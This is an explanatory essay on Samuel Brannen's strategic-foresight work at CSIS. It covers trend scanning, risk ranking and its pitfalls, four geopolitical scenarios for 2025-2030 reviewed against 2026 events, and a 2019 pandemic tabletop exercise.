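# Samuel Brannen's foresight and scenario methods at the CSIS Risk and Foresight Group

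## Brannen's group and how it scanned for trends and ranked risks

Samuel Brannen is a defence-policy analyst who directed the Risk and Foresight Group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, until he joined the US Defense Department in 2021. The group practised strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. Its staff tracked long-range trends, wrote accounts of alternative futures and ran crisis exercises for officials, congressional staff and business leaders. Brannen seems never to have applied these methods to advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most skilled intellectual work, including long tasks without supervision. Any application of them to advanced AI therefore extrapolates from his work.

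By 2014 Brannen had served in the Pentagon's policy office and was a senior fellow at CSIS, writing mostly about drones and other unmanned vehicles. In *Dawn or Dusk for Unmanned Systems?*, Brannen (2014) argued that the United States was throwing away its lead in them. He put the fall in Pentagon spending on them at 33.4 per cent in a single year, and warned that if this continued, the US military would have the same unmanned systems in 2025 as in 2014, but fewer of them. By the end of 2018 he was leading the Risk and Foresight Group. The Department of Defense (2021) lists him among the officials sworn in between 30 March and 10 May 2021, as deputy assistant secretary of defense for plans and posture.

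CSIS's *Risk and Foresight Group* says the group's charter covered both near-term geopolitical risk and futures from 2030 to 2050 and beyond. CSIS also wanted the group to experiment with scenario planning, modelling, simulation and gaming. Its regular products were a fortnightly newsletter on geopolitical risk for government and business, a long-running review of trends called Seven Revolutions, seminars for congressional staff of both parties, and CSIS's annual Global Security Forum. In *Seven Revolutions of Public Affairs*, Iventicheva describes Brannen leading a discussion of the seven trends, which she then examines for public-affairs professionals.

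The group's public activity ended soon after Brannen left. The last item on its web page is a report of 29 September 2021 by four other authors, and the page still lists details of the congressional seminars for April of that year as forthcoming. CSIS has since marked its *Strategic Futures* programme as inactive. That programme had a nearly identical description and housed the same newsletter and review of trends.

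### Terms

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 30 per cent chance that a certain country leaves a certain treaty before the end of next year. A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent account of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. In his warning about unmanned systems in 2025, Brannen extended a trend on the condition that nothing changed and gave no probability, so the warning was neither a forecast nor a scenario. Horizon scanning, the continuous and organised monitoring of trends and early signs of change, supplies material for both.

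Foresight practitioners use scenarios in several ways. A 2x2 scenario matrix combines two uncertain, high-impact variables, each with two outcomes, to produce four scenarios. In a scenario exercise, experts work through a fictional crisis. A wargame adds opposing players whose moves change the outcome. Backcasting starts from an imagined future and works back to the actions today that would avoid or reach it. A signpost is an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows which scenario the world is moving towards.

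### Scanning under seven headings

CSIS started Seven Revolutions in 1992, long before Brannen's group existed, and its headings have hardly changed. Peterson (2004), in *Seven Revolutions*, looked out to 2025 and listed population, resources and environmental damage, technology, information and knowledge, economic integration, conflict, and governance. In a fact sheet from about 2019, CSIS extended the horizon to 2050 and listed population, resources, technology, information, economics, security and governance.

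The staff divide each heading into three to five narrower trends, 28 in all on the fact sheet, and look for a published measurement or projection for each. For population, they give an expected 9.8 billion people by 2050, with the urban share rising from 55 to 68 per cent. For resources, they use the International Energy Agency's projection of a 27 per cent rise in energy demand by 2040. For governance, they use the democracy ratings of Freedom House, a US research and advocacy organisation. The group contributes mainly by choosing the trends and examining how they relate, and does very little original modelling. It places governance last because leaders have to cope with the issues under the other six headings together.

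A fixed list is useful because the scanner has to look at water supply or ageing even in a month when neither is in the news. But the scanner is also likely to miss trends that aren't on the list. The 28 trends on the fact sheet include terrorism, missiles and 3D printing, but not epidemic disease.

A pandemic followed within months, and in CSIS's *Covid-19 Reshapes the Future* (2020), Brannen and three junior colleagues went back through the seven headings to reassess each trend out to 2050. They collected early data on each trend, judged whether the pandemic was speeding it up, slowing it down or not affecting it, and asked which changes would last. They expected robots to spread faster, but thought the number of connected devices and the data these sent were largely unaffected. The pandemic had set globalisation back badly, but they expected it to endure, noting that people had predicted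 its end for decades. They also added a separate entry for disease under resources, next to climate change, and dropped the separate entry that water had on the fact sheet.

Two details in the July 2020 report show how unreliable the inputs to such a review can be. The number of migrants worldwide had reached 272 million in 2019, a level that earlier forecasters had not expected until 2050. Brannen's team had also followed a long decline in trust in government. That trust jumped to a record in an April 2020 survey but was falling again by June, so anyone who stopped scanning in April would have recorded a reversal of the decline.

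The team rated its confidence as high for the pandemic's direct effects but said that the knock-on effects could "only begin to be anticipated". It gave protest as an example. In March 2020 the group had published a report on mass protests around the world, which, according to APO's listing of Brannen's work, treated them as part of a decade-long trend. In early April the team predicted that Covid-19 would probably accelerate such movements. By late May the United States was the centre of a worldwide wave of protest against police brutality and systemic racism, and the team admitted that it had never anticipated this.

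The April prediction of "more protest" was only partly successful. The team got the direction right but gave no place, date or quantity, so almost any unrest in 2020 would have borne the prediction out, and an official in Washington could have read it without preparing for anything at home. CSIS's later foresight staff accept the general point. In CSIS's *Agency in an Age of Uncertainty*, the director of its newer Hess Center for New Frontiers calls megatrends, meaning long and sustained forces of change, insufficient predictors on their own, because an analyst who relies on them will miss the disruptions that redirect those trends.

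### Scanning a single year

Brannen also scanned for risks over much shorter periods. At the end of 2018 he wrote CSIS's *Five Risks to Watch in 2019*, which listed general uncertainty, upheaval in the car industry, tension between generations in the United States, "gray zone" competition (hostile acts that stay below the threshold of war) and a drift towards disorder in the Indo-Pacific. The second-quarter update, CSIS's *Five Risks to Watch in 2019* (2019), kept only general uncertainty and replaced the other four with weakening US alliances, pressure to split global supply chains, the appeal of alternatives to capitalism and gene-edited babies.

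In the update's section on uncertainty, Brannen revisited most of his earlier items and recorded what had happened. For instance, the budget dispute had produced the longest government shutdown in US history, while the Mueller investigation into Russian election interference had not yet moved markets. He also added North Korea, after a summit in Hanoi ended without a deal. Some of the old material reappears elsewhere under new names, such as worries about the Indo-Pacific, which are now in the item on alliances. But he did not explain why he dropped the four headings or say whether those risks had shrunk. Readers could not work this out themselves, because he had not originally assigned the risks probabilities.

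The item on gene editing is unusual because the news behind it came before the year covered by the first list. A Chinese scientist's announcement that he had altered the DNA of twin girls made news in November 2018. The item entered the list in the spring, just after leading researchers called for a moratorium. Attention to the risk had shifted considerably since November, with little change in the risk itself.

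### The proposal for ranking risks

Two years later, Brannen described this weakness in government planning in *A Better Way to Identify and Address Threats to National Security*, which CSIS published on 28 January 2021, eight days into the Biden administration. He argued that documents such as the National Security Strategy, which a new administration writes, tend to reflect the preferences of senior leaders, who have the same biases as anyone else. He named recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest events), anchoring (staying close to the first estimate one hears) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). The resulting strategies overstate some threats and understate others, or they are "laundry lists" that set no priorities. Congress adds to the distortion when it orders reports on single threats, because each report draws attention and money to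 its own subject.

Brannen also wanted planners to stop treating threats and risks as the same thing. A threat is something that could do harm, and its risk is the probability and impact of that harm. He argued that a strategy should start from risks.

1. The national security adviser commits to taking the results seriously and to presenting them to the principals, the cabinet-level officials who decide.
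2. Officials send the intelligence agencies a "data call", a request for their top threats, which they might link to a classified version of the agencies' annual threat assessment.
3. They ask allies with well-developed risk assessments of their own for input. Brannen suggested the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore.
4. Working-level staff from the different agencies discuss the combined list.
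5. The staff of the National Security Council, possibly with planners from other departments, grade each risk by probability, timeframe and impact.
6. The grades produce a list of the top immediate risks and the top emerging ones, which goes to the deputies and principals and informs the National Security Strategy.
7. The staff revise the list every year by the same process.

Parts of this method address the biases. Allies bring evidence that has not already been filtered through Washington, and a separate place for emerging risks keeps the current crisis from crowding them out. The method does less to prevent anchoring, because the graders hear everyone else's views in the discussion before they form their own. A private first round of grading would be an easy improvement. Brannen also left open how to combine the three grades into one ranking, and did not ask anyone to check the previous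 year's grades against events.

The usual way of combining them is to multiply probability by impact. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented risk | Probability in one year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals | 90% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Month-long national blackout, first estimate | 1% | $2,000 billion | $20 billion |
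| Month-long national blackout, second estimate | 0.3% | $2,000 billion | $6 billion |

The blackout ranks well above the ransomware on the first estimate, although it will almost certainly not happen this year, and below it on the second. The order flips at a probability of 0.45 per cent, and few experts could say with confidence whether a national blackout is more or less likely than that. The ranking also depends on the timeframe. If planners believe the probability is 0.3 per cent now but will be 1 per cent a year within a decade, the blackout ranks second on the immediate list and first on the emerging one.

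### When the scores mislead

Officials rarely grade in percentages. If they instead use scales from 1 to 5, they might give the ransomware 5 for probability and 2 for impact, and the blackout 1 and 5. Multiplying the grades gives 10 for the ransomware and 5 for the blackout. The ransomware now ranks higher whether the blackout's probability is 1 per cent or 0.3 per cent, because both earn the lowest grade.

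In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) studied the tables that many organisations use to set priorities by combining a grade for frequency with a grade for severity. He showed that a typical table can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under a tenth. He also found that when the severe hazards are the rare ones, the tables can lead to decisions worse than chance.

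For example, suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as high, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 has one high score, so the table rates it medium, but the product of its scores is 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.45 and severity 0.30 has two low scores, so the table rates it low, but its product is 0.135, about twice as large. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a smaller product than every low one.

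In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested whether this happens in practice, using Canadian data on twelve hazards from blood transfusion. Frequency and severity were strongly opposed in the data (a rank correlation of −0.81). Risks that differed a thousandfold shared the same low rating, but no observed hazard rated low posed a greater risk than one rated medium. Cox's reversal appeared only when the team added artificial data points from a curve they had fitted. They concluded that officials may keep using such tables to inform decisions, but not to drive them. This is less reassuring for the National Security Council than for a hospital, because the Canadian team had measured frequencies to work with. For very rare or unprecedented terrorist attacks, there is essentially no historical record, as the National Academies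 observed in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

Human adversaries make risk rankings even less reliable, because they can react to a ranking in ways that make it wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who learns the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and picks the middle one, reasoning that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two would probably fail.

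In their second case the attacker never sees the ranking. Both sides believe that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard one target, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or split the defence, cutting deaths at either target to 200,000. Splitting the defence saves more lives than guarding B, the obvious choice, if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work and switches to A if it will not. Splitting then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for guarding B alone.

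*Danger Zone*, a recent article on terrorism risk from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, responds to this objection. The objection assumes that attackers know how the defender assigns probabilities, and accepting it fully would mean never estimating any probability. Analysts who then fall back on words such as "likely" are still using an unstated prior belief. It is better to state the belief as a number and update it as evidence arrives. This answers Brown and Cox's first case well, but it doesn't address the second, where the attacker needs only better information about his own plans.

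Much of the damage can still be repaired within Brannen's procedure. Graders can write down probabilities instead of scores from 1 to 5, which removes the errors caused by coarse scales, and they can update those probabilities at the yearly revision. When they are unsure, they can give a range and look for choices that remain sound across all of it, roughly as Brown and Cox recommend.

If the experts in the invented example put the probability of the blackout anywhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent, its expected loss is between $2 billion and $20 billion, and nobody can say whether it outranks the ransomware at $9 billion. Suppose the government could spend $0.5 billion a year either to halve the damage from a blackout or to cut the damage from ransomware by a twentieth. The first measure saves between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on average, so it is worth buying anywhere in the range.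 The second saves only $0.45 billion, less than it costs. The government can therefore choose between the measures without knowing which risk ranks higher. This fits another point in *Danger Zone*, that in statistical theory a risk belongs to an action and not to a place.

The repair fails when experts cannot defend even a range. If the lower bound on the blackout's probability were one in a million, the same measure would save an average of $1 million a year at the lower bound and $10 billion a year at the upper bound, and the principals could not use the arithmetic to decide either way.

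## Building four alternative futures for 2025 to 2030

When experts cannot defend a probability, planners can still ask how their choices would fare in several different futures. In 2020, Brannen's group prepared a set of scenarios for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, whose Strategic Trends Division sponsored the project. CSIS published the results that September as *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030*. Brannen described four worlds that differ mainly in how much influence the United States and China have.

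### From trends to four worlds

Brannen and five CSIS colleagues started by reviewing the literature on the geopolitical, military and technology trends that would shape security from 2025 to 2030. A review covers more ground than any one expert can, but in 2020 much of the literature predated the pandemic.

They then sorted the trends in what they called a threat matrix, which separated high-impact trends that were very likely from those that were very uncertain. A very likely trend, such as the ageing of Japan's population, belongs in all four worlds, while a very uncertain one could go either way and so can make the worlds differ. Uncertainty makes risks harder to rank, because graders need a probability, but here it was a reason to give a trend more prominence.

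Next, Brannen interviewed defence and security experts, some of them inside the Pentagon. They kept to unclassified material and spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Officials can be franker on those terms, but outsiders cannot judge the choice of experts, and the methodology note does not say how many there were. Brannen also used a questionnaire before the interviews to record views that the conversation had not yet influenced.

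Brannen prepared topics for the semi-structured interviews but could follow up on the answers. He concentrated on why the experts disagreed, which is more useful than averaging their answers because a disagreement often comes from a hidden assumption that planners can then monitor.

*World Order after Covid-19*, a May 2020 piece by Brannen, Hicks, Jones and colleagues that was apparently separate from the project, is a good example. Seth Jones thought US alliances might stay robust until 2025 to 2030, partly because he expected future presidents of either party to favour a stronger alliance framework. Rebecca Hersman thought the alliances would probably weaken as Europeans hedged against unpredictable American leadership. She also expected lasting damage from the Trump administration's "extortionist approach" to talks with South Korea and Japan about US bases. Brannen and colleagues wrote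 in their summary that alliances would hold, though allies would be more selective about when to side with Washington. The summary left out Hersman's dissent and the assumption behind Jones's view.

Brannen kept revising the matrix as the interviews went on. At the end, the team used the trends with the highest impact and the greatest uncertainty as the axes of a 2x2 scenario matrix. Brannen said the variables were the relative influence and leadership of the United States and China, and the relationship between the two countries, but most of the findings read as if one axis was American influence and the other Chinese influence. That would give one world in which both countries are strong, one in which both have lost ground, and two in which only one is strong.

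The team wrote a narrative for each world. CSIS's video and design studio, the Dracopoulos iDeas Lab, then turned these into four videos meant to test policymakers' preconceptions. Writing a narrative forces a team to explain how the parts of a world fit together, and a busy official is more likely to watch a video than to study a matrix.

### The geopolitical findings

Brannen concluded that world order was fragmenting without a clear organising principle. He judged "loose multipolarity" the most likely outcome for the coming decade, ahead of dominance by one power or a two-sided contest like the Cold War. In every scenario, India, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and others acted independently enough to dilute American and Chinese strength.

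The United States and China did not fully cooperate in any of the four futures. They could work together on a few shared interests when American influence equalled or exceeded China's, and their competition intensified in every future except the one where China's influence fell furthest. Washington could gain a lasting advantage over Beijing through its allies, but only if it was willing to act multilaterally and the allies thought the benefits of American leadership outweighed the burdens. US alliances generally held, and they were more stable and predictable in Europe than in Asia or the Middle East.

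Russia remained the most troublesome country for the United States and its allies despite its economic decline. It adjusted its foreign policy according to how strong it thought it was relative to China and the United States, so Brannen expected volatility between Moscow and Beijing, whose ties "may have reached a high-water mark". The danger of war between countries rose as American influence fell, especially when China had also lost influence and the world had recovered badly from Covid-19. Iran was most aggressive when it sensed a weaker American commitment to the Middle East, while North Korea was more willing to negotiate when the United States was stronger and China weaker. The team also ranked technologies to watch and thought some technological surprise was inevitable.

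### Problems with the reasoning

The team used American and Chinese influence to define the four scenarios, so the scenarios had to differ in that influence. Brannen wrote that, according to the scenarios, it would play a "preponderant role" in key regions, but the scenarios add no evidence for that claim. If the team had instead crossed the severity of climate damage with the pace of technological change, those two variables would have seemed to dominate. The evidence for the importance of American and Chinese influence is in the literature and the interviews, and it may be good.

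The matrix also placed a strong United States that wants its alliances at the same end of the axis as one that doesn't, though the two are very different. Brannen was aware of this difference, since he made willingness to act multilaterally a condition of American success, but the matrix had no separate place for it.

His claim that loose multipolarity was the most likely order has a different weakness. He published no probabilities for the four worlds and no method for deriving the ranking. An analyst could calculate an order's probability by multiplying the probability of each world by the probability of that order within it, then adding the results. All the numbers in this example are invented.

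| World | Chance of loose multipolarity in that world | Probability of the world, analyst A | Probability of the world, analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strong, China weak | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Both strong | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| US weak, China strong | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Both weak | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall chance of loose multipolarity | | 34% | 69% |

The two analysts accept the same four narratives, but B thinks loose multipolarity is twice as likely as A does. Brannen may simply have meant that other powers dilute American and Chinese strength in all four worlds, in which case the probabilities of the worlds hardly matter. The result would then depend on what the team wrote into each narrative. The team may have held this view from the start, since the May piece already described a fragmented order in which several poles compete and cooperate.

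Many scenario planners would say that asking for probabilities misses the point. *Scenarios That Could Define 2035* (2025), from a later CSIS project, says the aim was to understand the future, not predict it, and that scenarios help planners find warning signs and prevent bad outcomes. George Wright, a scholar of strategy at the University of Strathclyde, told Open Philanthropy (2016) that he saw scenario planning as an alternative to probabilistic forecasting. On this view, an official who finds that a plan works in only one of four worlds has learned something useful, however likely each world is.

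This is a good defence of the four worlds, but it doesn't cover the statement that one order is most likely, which is a forecast without a probability. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) surveyed 357 strategists and foresight practitioners about the world in 2035 and presented their answers in a separate part of the report. Brannen could have done something similar with his questionnaire.

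### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In October 2020, a few weeks after Brannen's project appeared, Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* proposed a way to keep scenarios and still learn which of them was becoming more likely. They thought scenarios alone often leave officials with too wide a range of futures. A RAND report from that summer, for instance, had described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock also warned that a detailed story tends to seem more probable than it is. People may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

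Forecasts are often too narrow. In a tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best volunteers scored 30 per cent better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information. But even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so in 2020 they could have said little directly about 2025 to 2030. Their questions must also pass a "clairvoyance test", which means a clairvoyant could answer them without asking for clarification. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test because people disagree about what counts as a threat.

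Scoblic and Tetlock therefore wanted analysts to break each scenario down into a cluster of short-term questions that serve as signposts, and to have forecasters put a probability on each. For the triumphant China they suggested three:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than ten per cent in 2023?
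- When will China's global television network have more weekly viewers than Voice of America among African audiences?

Officials should not conclude much from a change in one forecast, but if the forecasts across a whole cluster move the same way, they have a reason to rethink their strategy and can do so before any of the events happen. The questions should cover varied subjects so that one dramatic development doesn't count for too much, and the answers to some should be able to disprove the scenario.

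Brannen's finding on China and Russia would have suited this treatment. Suppose that in 2020 an analyst thought it equally likely that the two countries' ties had peaked or would keep deepening. She asks whether they will agree on a gas price for Power of Siberia 2, a planned pipeline, by the end of 2025. She puts the chance of agreement at 40 per cent if ties keep deepening and 10 per cent if they have peaked. An agreement would raise her probability of deepening ties from 50 to 80 per cent, but no agreement would lower it only to 40 per cent. That would be weak evidence because she thought no agreement was more likely in either case, so she would need other questions to learn much more.

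Brannen's published findings include no signposts of this kind. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of the method on its forecasting platform, Foretell. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), about 1,000 forecasters on the platform could predict measures such as the level of US-China trade and the size of Pentagon grants for AI research. The early results favoured two scenarios, both with growing tension between the countries and more Pentagon investment in AI. CSET's *Future Indices* acknowledges a gap between what the researchers could measure and what they wanted to measure. Trade figures, for example, are only a rough guide to tension.

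Agachi and Jørgensen of RAND and Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus have since developed the idea in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They break scenarios into drivers and observable signals, turn the signals into questions, and choose among them by the value of the information an answer would provide. When an answer contradicts a key assumption, they re-examine the scenario.

### The findings in 2026

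Events through 2030 can only partly test Brannen's findings. Only one future will occur, so nobody will learn whether he described the others accurately. A match with one of his four futures would not show much skill, because four very different futures cover a wide range of outcomes. His claims about all four are easier to test. If events contradict one of these claims, the set of futures was too narrow.

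His suggestion that China-Russia ties had peaked looks wrong so far. In its August 2026 *China-Russia Fact Sheet*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, called cooperation unprecedented and said China had become indispensable to Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China's oil purchases help fund the Russian government, and goods with both civilian and military uses keep its weapons programmes running. The commission has no interest in exaggerating these benefits to Moscow. Wishnick (2026), in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy*, also found notable progress in military cooperation since 2022. Putin, who has an obvious interest in saying so, told Xi in November that trade had reached a new high, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China-Russia relations bring stability, certainty to turbulent world* (2026).

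Brannen was more accurate about the tensions between Russia and China. The commission listed Russia's unease at being the junior partner, differences over nuclear doctrine and competing regional ambitions. According to Meduza's *Xi calls ties with Russia 'firm as a mountain'* (2026), the leaders failed in May to agree on a price or a construction timetable for Power of Siberia 2. Hryniv (2026), in *Putin's Ukraine invasion has made Russia China's junior partner*, took Putin's failure to win Chinese backing for the pipeline as a sign of Russia's reduced status. The invasion left Russia much less free to shift between China and the United States than Brannen had expected. Ties could still weaken before 2030, but they are already much stronger than in 2020.

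The general finding on alliances has held up better than its comparison of Europe with Asia. Fix and Terkhorn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO*, described a rift in June 2026 over European reluctance to support the US-Israeli war against Iran. The United States had announced that it would remove about 5,000 troops from Germany and conduct a six-month review of its forces in Europe. It was also reportedly considering cutting the number of F-15 and F-16 fighters assigned to NATO by a third.

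In Asia, President Trump announced in August that the United States would sharply reduce joint exercises with South Korea, as Smith recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's South Korea Social Post Poses Risks for the United States*. Buruma (2026), in *The Donald Trump shock in East Asia*, judged the consequences of Trump's behaviour even more serious there than in Europe. Foster (2026), in *Even after midterms, Trump's still a problem for Seoul and Tokyo*, called the damage to Japan and South Korea serious but not crippling. The alliances survive in both regions, and it is no longer clear that Europe's is steadier. Much of the strain arose because Trump did not want the stronger alliance framework that Jones had assumed. With a signpost for that assumption, planners would have known to revisit the finding once Trump returned to office.

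The Iran war also complicates the link between war and American weakness. In Brannen's account, Iran grew more aggressive as the American commitment to the Middle East weakened. In 2026 the United States itself went to war against Iran, and its quarrel with allies over the war sped up its withdrawal from European security. One war cannot refute a claim about how the average danger changes, but this war helped to reduce American influence in Europe, whereas in Brannen's account the loss of influence came first.

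Brannen's claim about loose multipolarity is even harder to check. Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders (2025), in *Evolving Strategies and Relationship Trajectories*, wrote of three great powers, while Al Majalla's *Three scenarios for a post-Trump world* argues that strong structural forces favour a two-sided rivalry between the United States and China. Both descriptions could fit the same facts, because Brannen did not say how many powers, or what distribution of military and economic strength, would count as loose multipolarity.

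## Running a crisis exercise: the 2019 workshop on emerging technologies

The four futures covered the whole international order, but CSIS also ran exercises on single emergencies. In October 2019, about 20 experts in global health, the biosciences, emergency response, economics and national security met at its Washington headquarters to work through an imaginary pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. The following March, Kathleen Hicks and Brannen wrote in *We Predicted a Coronavirus Pandemic. Here’s What Policymakers Could Have Seen Coming* that they had wanted to "stress-test" the American approach to health crises that could affect national security. Hicks led CSIS's International Security Program at the time and became deputy secretary of defense in 2021.

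The pandemic was one of three scenarios at that year's workshop for the Global Security Forum. The other two concerned China's military use of AI and a state cyberattack combined with disinformation. The workshop was about how the US government should manage emerging technologies, which is probably why CSIS chose a virus that scientists had modified.

### A world three months into an outbreak

*Scenario 1 Outline* (2020), a blog post, reproduces the pandemic scenario, which is set in January 2025. About three months earlier, an employee of a Berlin laboratory carried a modified coronavirus to the city's Tegel airport and flew to New York. He spread it at John F. Kennedy airport and in five places in Manhattan before going into hospital the day after he landed. By January the virus had infected 800 million people and killed 25 million of them. People could pass it on while their symptoms were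 too mild to notice, and hardly anyone was immune. The world economy was in recession, many governments had banned travel despite international agreements, and a vaccine was months away from a workable trial.

CSIS left the cause of the release open. In the scenario, investigators traced the virus to the laboratory and ruled out a state attack and the terrorist groups that claimed responsibility. They could not tell whether the employee had smuggled the virus out or caught it by accident. He had posted extreme views on overpopulation, but the laboratory also had several safety flaws, and he died insisting that he was innocent. The uncertainty is useful in an exercise because it stops participants from settling on one remedy. Stricter staff vetting would help stop a saboteur, while better protective equipment would help prevent an accident, and officials may have to spend the money before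 they know which happened.

Starting three months into the outbreak leaves more time for its economic and diplomatic effects, but participants cannot practise the decisions of the first weeks, when testing and tracing might still keep an outbreak small. In the scenario, the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency only when 800 million people have caught the virus. The WHO declared one for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when countries had confirmed fewer than 10,000 cases.

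### Working back to the present

The experts then had to work back from January 2025 to the policies of 2019. In WUSA9's *Meet the people who predicted Coronavirus last October*, Brannen compared this to the ghost in *A Christmas Carol* who shows Scrooge a future he can still avoid.

The table applies this backcasting to three conditions in the scenario. The decisions are illustrations and did not come from the workshop.

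| Condition in January 2025 | What could have gone differently | Decision in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A virus has escaped from an unsafe laboratory | Inspectors find the flaws before the release | Pay for biosafety research and inspections |
| Travellers without noticeable symptoms have spread the virus | Airports test travellers instead of looking for fever | Prepare to produce tests for a new virus quickly |
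| A vaccine trial is still months away | Researchers already have a vaccine against a related virus | Fund coronavirus vaccines between outbreaks |

The first decision helps only if the next pandemic starts in a laboratory. The other two would help wherever the virus came from, so a planner with a limited budget should usually prefer them, unless laboratory accidents are by far the most likely cause.

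The scenario encouraged participants to recommend more money for biosafety. It described biosafety as badly neglected and cited a CSIS brief, published two months before the workshop, that called for more federal funding. Participants who made that recommendation may have been partly repeating what they had just read. The four futures created the same problem for participants' conclusions about American and Chinese influence.

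Brannen told WUSA9 that the scenario assumed markets would panic before the disease had its full effect and governments would take extraordinary measures to support their economies. He said the experts found that these measures did little to restore confidence, because people first had to feel safe again. A government can replace a restaurant's lost income, for example, but its customers may still stay at home.

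He also said the exercise had exposed weaknesses in the international system. The WHO was responsible for coordinating the response but was relatively weak, and even European Union members were failing to cooperate. He said Italy had asked the EU for help and received none, and trucks carrying masks had been stopped between Germany and Switzerland. Those European cases date from 2020, so they support the experts' concern about cooperation but did not come from the exercise.

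CSIS published the workshop's wider conclusions in January 2020. In *Twin Pillars*, Haig, Schmidt and colleagues called the US government's record on governing emerging technologies mixed at best and inadequate to the scale of the problem. They recommended changes at home and in dealings with other countries. CSIS's launch announcement, *Global Security Forum* (2020), called for more cooperation within government, between governments, and with private companies.

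Almost any crisis involving technology would support a call for more cooperation. Bates, Brannen and Kaplan (2020) acknowledged this limitation in *A New Era for U.S. Alliances*. Their workshop brought together 60 experts and again used three scenarios, this time about alliances. *A New Era for U.S. Alliances* reports that the experts clearly agreed on the challenges and opportunities, but says that finding clear strategies would take more detailed study.

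### A discussion, not a wargame

The 2019 pandemic session was closer to a guided discussion than to a "wargame", as WUSA9 called it. Hicks and Brannen described experts working through a crisis together and mentioned no opposing teams. The 2020 workshop, which probably followed a similar format, had three moderators for its three scenarios, and the experts finished by recommending steps to take in the present.

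A wargame is more likely than a guided discussion to expose conflicts like the one over the stopped masks. Experts in a discussion can easily agree that neighbouring countries should share medical supplies in a pandemic. But in a game, someone playing a German government short of masks might stop the trucks, and the player for Switzerland would then have to respond. A discussion is cheaper, though, and can cover more policies in a day, so it may be the better choice when planners don't yet know which problems deserve a full game.

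Neither format shows whether an agency can do what it promises. An official could promise to send ventilators from a stockpile without learning that half of them don't work. Stern, in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, distinguishes tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss what they would do, from functional exercises, in which they do it, for example by moving stockpiled supplies, handing out protective equipment or caring for pretend patients. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs Brown University's Pandemic Center, told him that many of the failings during Covid-19 arose because officials had not done enough functional exercises.

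### Whether CSIS predicted Covid-19

Politico published Hicks and Brannen's article in March 2020 under the headline "We Predicted a Coronavirus Pandemic." Later that month, Brannen and Hersman appeared in *Ahead of the Game* (2020), a CSIS video whose description called the simulation "prescient" and said it had "predicted" something very similar to the real pandemic.

The scenario closely resembled the COVID-19 pandemic in some ways, though much else was different. CSIS had imagined a new coronavirus that people with mild symptoms could spread, followed by travel bans, recession and government stimulus. New York, the first American city hit in the scenario, became the centre of the first US wave in the real pandemic.

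| | CSIS scenario | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Late 2024 | Late 2019 |
| First known outbreak | Berlin | Wuhan, China |
| Origin | A modified laboratory strain | Still disputed |
| Toll after about three months | 800 million infections, 25 million deaths | Under 1 million confirmed cases, about 40,000 confirmed deaths |
| Vaccine after about three months | Months away from a workable trial | First human trial under way |

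Confirmed figures missed many infections and some deaths, but not nearly enough to close a gap of several hundredfold in the number of deaths.

The viruses were also less alike in deadliness than the figures suggest. When Brannen compared the exercise with events, he gave WUSA9 a figure of 3.15 per cent, close to the scenario's 3.125 per cent. The WHO had reported in early March that about 3.4 per cent of people with confirmed Covid-19 had died. But the scenario's figure was the share of all infected people who died, and later estimates of that share for Covid-19 were about 1 per cent or lower. The scenario's figure looks precise only because it is 25 million deaths divided by 800 million infections.

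More importantly, CSIS had made no forecast, since it gave no probability that a coronavirus pandemic would occur by 2025 or any other date. If the cyberattack had come first, CSIS could have published the same headline about that scenario. The 2020 workshop also had a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2025. China did not do so, but that scenario should not count as a failed prediction, for the same reason that the coronavirus scenario should not count as a successful one.

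The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran a similar exercise, Event 201, in the same month as CSIS's. Its fictional coronavirus jumped from livestock to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), the center denied having predicted the outbreak in China. It had explicitly said the scenario was not a prediction, and the assumptions behind the scenario's death toll did not match the new virus. The center issued the statement on 24 January, the day CSIS launched *Twin Pillars*.

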